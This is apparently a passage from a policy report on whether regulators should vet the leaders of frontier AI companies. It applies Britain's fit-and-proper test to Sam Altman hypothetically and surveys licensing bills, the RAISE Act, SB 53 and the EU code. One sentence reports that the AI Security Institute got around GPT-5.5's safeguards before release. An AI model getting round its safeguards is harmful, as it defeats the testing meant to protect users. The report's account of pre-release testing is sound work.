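Musk's lawsuit sought to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, among other remedies. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The judge adopted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, and no court has ruled on whether Altman lied to his board.

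### Applying the British test to Altman

No regulator has assessed Altman. The hypothetical exercise below is this report's own. It applies Britain's three criteria to the public record as if a regulator with the FCA's powers had covered OpenAI in November 2023, and it makes no finding about Altman.

The burden of proof would have depended on the date of the assessment. On 16 November Altman was in post, so a regulator that wanted to remove him would have had to prove its case. Five days later OpenAI was reappointing him after dismissing him, so it would presumably have needed fresh approval and had to show that he was fit and proper. The dismissal would have been relevant evidence.

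Most of the allegations concern Altman's honesty. A regulator could have demanded the safety board's records, the legal department's messages about GPT-4 Turbo, the minutes of board meetings and the startup fund's documents. It could also have questioned Kwon, which Sutskever never did. It would probably have known within weeks whether the lawyers had given the advice Altman allegedly described. The FCA won its case against Jes Staley by similarly comparing a statement with emails.

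It could also have asked for a reference from Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman used to run. Sutskever's memo alleged that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, but Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has publicly denied that it fired Altman.

Altman's state of mind would have stayed in dispute. Even if the lawyers had given no such advice, he might have misunderstood a conversation rather than lied. Telling two executives different things can be deceit, but it can also come from indecision or a wish to avoid an argument. Failing to tell directors about ChatGPT is clearer evidence of poor communication than of dishonesty.

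The regulator would have been sensible to withhold approval while it investigated. An outright refusal on 21 November would have rested largely on one person's screenshots. If the documents then showed that Altman had knowingly made a false statement about a safety review, the regulator could have refused approval and would have had a serious argument for banning him. Without such a document, it would probably have had to approve him.

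The formal criteria of training, experience and time would have given a regulator few grounds to question Altman's competence. He had led OpenAI through the launch of ChatGPT and had kept the loyalty of nearly all its staff. But a regulator could have obtained the complaints that Murati put in writing in September 2022, in which she described "constant panic" and priorities that kept changing, and asked other executives whether they agreed. They might well have disagreed about whether this was bad management or normal for a company growing that fast.

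A refusal on these grounds would have been very hard to defend, so approval with conditions would have been more realistic. For example, the regulator could have required someone other than Altman to decide which models need a safety review and to report directly to the board. This would have dealt with Murati's most serious allegation without anyone having to prove it.

The directors' competence was arguably the bigger problem. A British regulator might never have interviewed Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, because ordinary non-executives do not need its approval. The European Central Bank assesses the board as a whole as well as each director, so it would have been more likely to notice the board's inexperience.

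Financial soundness is the easiest criterion, because nobody at the trial seems to have alleged that Altman had failed to pay his debts. His investments raise the issue of conflicts of interest, which belongs under honesty. Musk's lawyer challenged him for telling a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, without mentioning an indirect interest through another company. Altman said he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate. Zilis was uneasy about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had invested, but confirmed that both men had told the board about their stakes. A regulator could have required a full list of Altman's holdings and barred him from any decision that affected them.

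### Whether a regulator would have done better

Toner and McCauley concluded in The Economist that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and called for government regulation. The crisis supports their argument. The board used its legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last, because his supporters could move to Microsoft and keep working under him there.

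An industry-wide ban would also have barred Microsoft from putting Altman in charge of a frontier AI laboratory. This is a bigger advantage than the regulator's independence, because OpenAI's directors were already formally independent but had no authority over other companies.

A regulator could not have banned Altman over a weekend. The Staley case took years, even with clearer documents. If the regulator had merely withheld approval, OpenAI would have needed another chief executive for weeks or months while its staff considered other offers, and the regulator could not have stopped them from resigning. Microsoft and hundreds of employees would have told ministers that an official was destroying a leading technology company because of some screenshots, and ministers might have pressed the regulator to relent or changed the law. The political pressure would be greater now. By the time of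 the verdict, OpenAI was worth $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The stronger case is for a regulator that gets involved earlier. Murati wrote down her complaints fourteen months before the dismissal, and Sutskever spent about a year secretly collecting evidence because he thought Altman would shut down any discussion. If they had trusted a regulator enough to report their concerns, it could have checked their claims while Altman was still in post and before anyone threatened to leave. They might not have done so, because Murati wanted Altman to stay and Sutskever feared leaks. But after most of a day under oath, Sutskever still could not say whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through its safety review, and a regulator could have found out by asking OpenAI for the file.

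## Proposals to vet AI leaders and to name who answers for safety

Most plans for regulating frontier AI developers would have a public body examine their models or procedures, but very few would have it vet the people in charge.

### What the licensing plans would check

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested that governments could license the release, and perhaps the development, of the most capable models. Their minimum safety standards cover risk assessments, scrutiny by outside experts, release rules that depend on the assessed risk, and monitoring after release. None of these standards tests the character or competence of a company's officers.

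*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a more detailed proposal from the British campaign group ControlAI, would turn the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, into an independent regulator. A developer would need a licence to train any model using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and would have to show how it would reduce the risks and shut the system down. Large data centres and companies that build on licensed models would also need licences. The plan does not include a test of officers.

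In the United States, the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) would base permits on audits by independent private firms. Its other main policies are hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. They do not include a test of officers. A federal bill from July 2026 comes a little closer, because it would have outside verifiers assess a developer's governance as well as its safety measures, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). A verifier might well notice that a chief executive keeps overruling the safety team, but would be assessing the company rather than the executive.

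Anderljung and colleagues worry that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. This could happen even under an honest and able chief executive, so there is good reason to focus on the model. A good test would catch the danger whoever ran the company. But outsiders can't test everything, so a regulator will depend partly on the company's reports about its own models, and therefore on the honesty of the people who write and approve them.

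One bill, the New York State Senate's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act*, does test people. An applicant for a licence would have to name every officer and principal under oath. New York's secretary of state could refuse the licence if they found that the "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" of the applicant, or of anyone associated with it, did not deserve public confidence. The wording is very close to the test for licensed lenders in New York's Banking Law.

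The secretary would have to make a finding against the applicant, whereas a British bank has to satisfy the regulator that its candidate is suitable. The licence would also belong to the company. If the secretary later learned something about an executive that would clearly have justified a refusal, the remedy would be to suspend or revoke that licence, a penalty as blunt as the one Ofcom could have used against Sky.

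The bill also applies far beyond frontier AI, to systems that manage patient records, guide vehicles or score credit, so one department might have to judge the officers of a huge number of companies. That would encourage the box-ticking that MPs criticised at the FSA.

Elsewhere, vetting AI leaders has come up only occasionally. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, cited the fit and proper test as a lesson AI regulation could take from finance. In 2023 a commentary from IMD, a Swiss business school, called for psychological testing of AI leaders. The British test mostly looks at what a person has already done, whereas a psychological test would have to predict how someone will behave under pressures that few people have ever faced. There are too few leaders of frontier developers to find out whether the scores predict anything, and candidates would have a strong incentive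 to give the answers that look best. A regulator could more easily defend a decision before a tribunal if it were based on references and court records.

Some experts support vetting by the companies themselves. Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *AGI Safety Governance Practices*, sent 92 experts a list of 50 things leading AI labs should do, and 51 replied. One item was rigorous background checks before a lab appoints directors, senior executives and key employees. On average the respondents agreed with it, but they also agreed with the other 49 items, so this is weak evidence that they thought it a priority.

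### Hassabis and the missing half of FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

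FINRA regulates individuals as well as firms. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) notes that FINRA licenses securities professionals. Brokers and their supervisors must register and pass exams, and FINRA can bar a person from working for any of its member firms.

Hassabis's proposal doesn't include this feature. His body would test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US. Hassabis mentions vetting people only in a list of good practices that labs would be "encouraged" to adopt, which includes "vetting key personnel". The labs would do this vetting themselves, and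 the proposal states no standard for it. It comes right after cybersecurity in the list, so he may mean screening for spies rather than for unsuitable chief executives.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model. He wants a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The FAA also licenses people, including pilots and mechanics, and requires airlines to put qualified people in posts such as director of safety. In both cases, product inspection is the part of the analogy that has attracted attention.

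Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had considered a FINRA-like body to vet models. A draft executive order circulated inside the government but stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. If officials revive the order, they could add a register of people who may approve the release of a frontier model, and a power to remove people from that register. In 2023, this power would have applied to Microsoft as well as OpenAI.

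### Who answers for safety now

Naming the person who answers for safety is a smaller step than vetting them, and New York almost required it. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 required large developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December but negotiated changes, which she signed into law on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

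That duty was dropped, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* instead requires a developer to describe its "internal governance practices" and to give the state three contacts, who need not be senior. The state will not publish their details, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. From January 2027 the attorney general can seek penalties from the company, but not its executives, of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

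Developers must also tell the state who owns them, but the state does not assess the owners. A private company has to list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while a publicly traded one has to list only those with at least 50%, so many companies would have nobody to list after going public.

The Act does forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An investigator could prove such a case from internal documents, as the FCA did against Jes Staley. An office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which already expects banks to vet their directors and senior officers, will administer the Act. The office can add reporting requirements, so it could perhaps ask each developer to name a responsible executive after all.

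California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same language on internal governance, as Pozza and colleagues point out. It doesn't make companies name anyone responsible for safety either, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the company. Its most useful provision for personal accountability requires large developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously, and to pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter, except to those a report accuses. Such a channel might have brought Ilya Sutskever's concerns about Altman to OpenAI's board sooner, and it would leave a record of what the directors knew.

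The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most specific about roles. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assign oversight of serious risks to a board committee, and day-to-day ownership of those risks to operational managers. A member of the executive team, who cannot also run research or product development, must support and monitor this work. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, provides assurance. The European Commission's AI Office reviews the company's account of these arrangements but does not approve the people in these roles. Signing is voluntary, but if a company breaks the underlying law, the *AI Act*, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

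Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to make sure it follows its policy on increasingly capable models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took the job in October 2024. Under the policy at that time, the officer approved decisions on training and release and had to tell the board about serious breaches. The officer is the nearest equivalent to a British senior manager with a statement of responsibilities. But Anthropic wrote the job description and chose the person, and no regulator can penalise the officer for doing the job badly. Kaplan was also the company's chief science officer, and the European code's separation of roles seems intended to prevent that combination.

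OpenAI relies on its Safety and Security Committee to oversee safety. In September 2024, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee. It can delay a release until the company has dealt with the committee's safety concerns. The other directors are the main check on the committee, although the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that OpenAI keep it when the company restructured in October 2025.

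In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own safety framework required for a model so capable of hacking. OpenAI replied that it had complied because the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI had broken SB 53, but the law would penalise the company rather than Kolter or Altman.

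ControlAI's second proposal, a 2026 draft called the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, goes to the opposite extreme. It would ban the development of AI that could overpower the British state, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Anyone partly responsible for a company's offence would also be guilty, unless they could show that they did not intend to contribute to it, could not reasonably have known and took all reasonable steps. Courts would have to consider an offender's seniority when sentencing. Parliament abandoned a similar burden of proof for bankers, even though they risked only fines and bans. The bill includes no vetting, so it would apply to executives only after they had committed an offence.

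The FCA's own work on AI deals with how financial firms use the technology. The regulator considers that the SM&CR already covers this use. If a bank's lending model treats customers unfairly, a senior manager at the bank may have to answer for it under the duty of responsibility. The duty does not extend to executives at the company that trained the model.

### Obstacles to copying the financial regime

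There is no agreed way to measure competence in AI safety. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that there is no settled science even for assessing the models, and experts who can't agree on whether a model is safe will struggle to agree on who is good at making models safe. A regulator could instead set a modest minimum by asking a prospective chief executive what the company's last risk assessment found, what result would stop a release and who could overrule the safety team. The FSA could see that Paul Flowers knew little about banking without having a theory of good banking. A regulator could also check a candidate's honesty without taking any view on AI safety.

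Founders are a harder problem because they are harder to replace. A bank can usually find another chief executive, but OpenAI's staff refused to accept a replacement for Sam Altman. The best answer is probably to approve founders with conditions, as in the hypothetical assessment of Altman. This works less well where the founder also controls most of the shareholder votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, and can replace directors who try to enforce the conditions. The regulator would then also need power over owners, such as regulators had over James Packer, who sold his stake in Crown Resorts under pressure.

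There are few frontier developers and few people with experience of running one, so a company whose candidate fails may have no obvious alternative, and the regulator will know that. The pool is wider for some posts, such as head of risk, which someone from aviation or nuclear power could fill. The small number of developers also makes thorough vetting practical. The PRA interviews only a small share of its many candidates, but if ten AI companies each had six posts that required approval, a regulator could interview all 60 people at length and talk to their former colleagues.

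A British regulator has little power over companies based in California. Even ControlAI's bill exempts activity wholly outside the UK. Regulators usually get leverage over foreign companies by controlling access to customers, and ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* observes that such access is the only reason Hassabis offers foreign developers to submit to an American body. Britain already uses this leverage on foreign banks, and its regulators can require approval for people at a parent company who have significant influence over the British firm. But the British market is much smaller than the American one, and an AI company could release its products later in the UK, or not at all. Britain could probably require an approved head of UK operations, but that person would have no say over what the company trains. New York is in a stronger position, because the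 RAISE Act covers any frontier model operating in the state, wherever the developer is based.

Regulators are also short of expertise. The Council on Foreign Relations calls people who can test frontier models the scarcest resource, and says that they increasingly work for private companies. This shortage is a serious problem for testing models, but a much smaller one for vetting people. A regulator mostly needs investigators, lawyers and the power to demand documents to find out whether an executive lied about a safety review. Governments also have some technical help. The AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before the model's release, according to *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026).

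Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, is more worried about politics. He argues that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president. The power to judge leaders' fitness would be especially easy to abuse, because "fitness" leaves an official far more discretion than a published test of a model does. A government could use it to threaten a chief executive who had criticised a minister or turned down a military contract.

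Narrow grounds, written reasons and a full appeal, like the one Staley had, would reduce that danger. Gadinis would go further and leave the rules to an independent board, as accounting does, with auditors checking that each lab follows them. Public regulators can veto appointments to the international accounting board but have no other power over it. The lab auditors would check procedures, so someone would still have to judge the leaders. A private body would also need funding. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding to the fees that issuers paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, and wants the writing of standards to be funded only from outside the industry.

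Vetting would do least about competitive pressure. Hassabis describes the industry as being in an intense commercial and geopolitical race, and an honest, capable chief executive may still cut testing short when a rival is about to release a better model. A replacement would face the same pressure. Rules that bind every developer would help more, and Hassabis suggests that his standards body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. A personal duty might still make some difference. An executive who could be fined for skipping a safety review can give investors a reason for delay that they will understand. That reason is much weaker if rival executives don't face the same fine.
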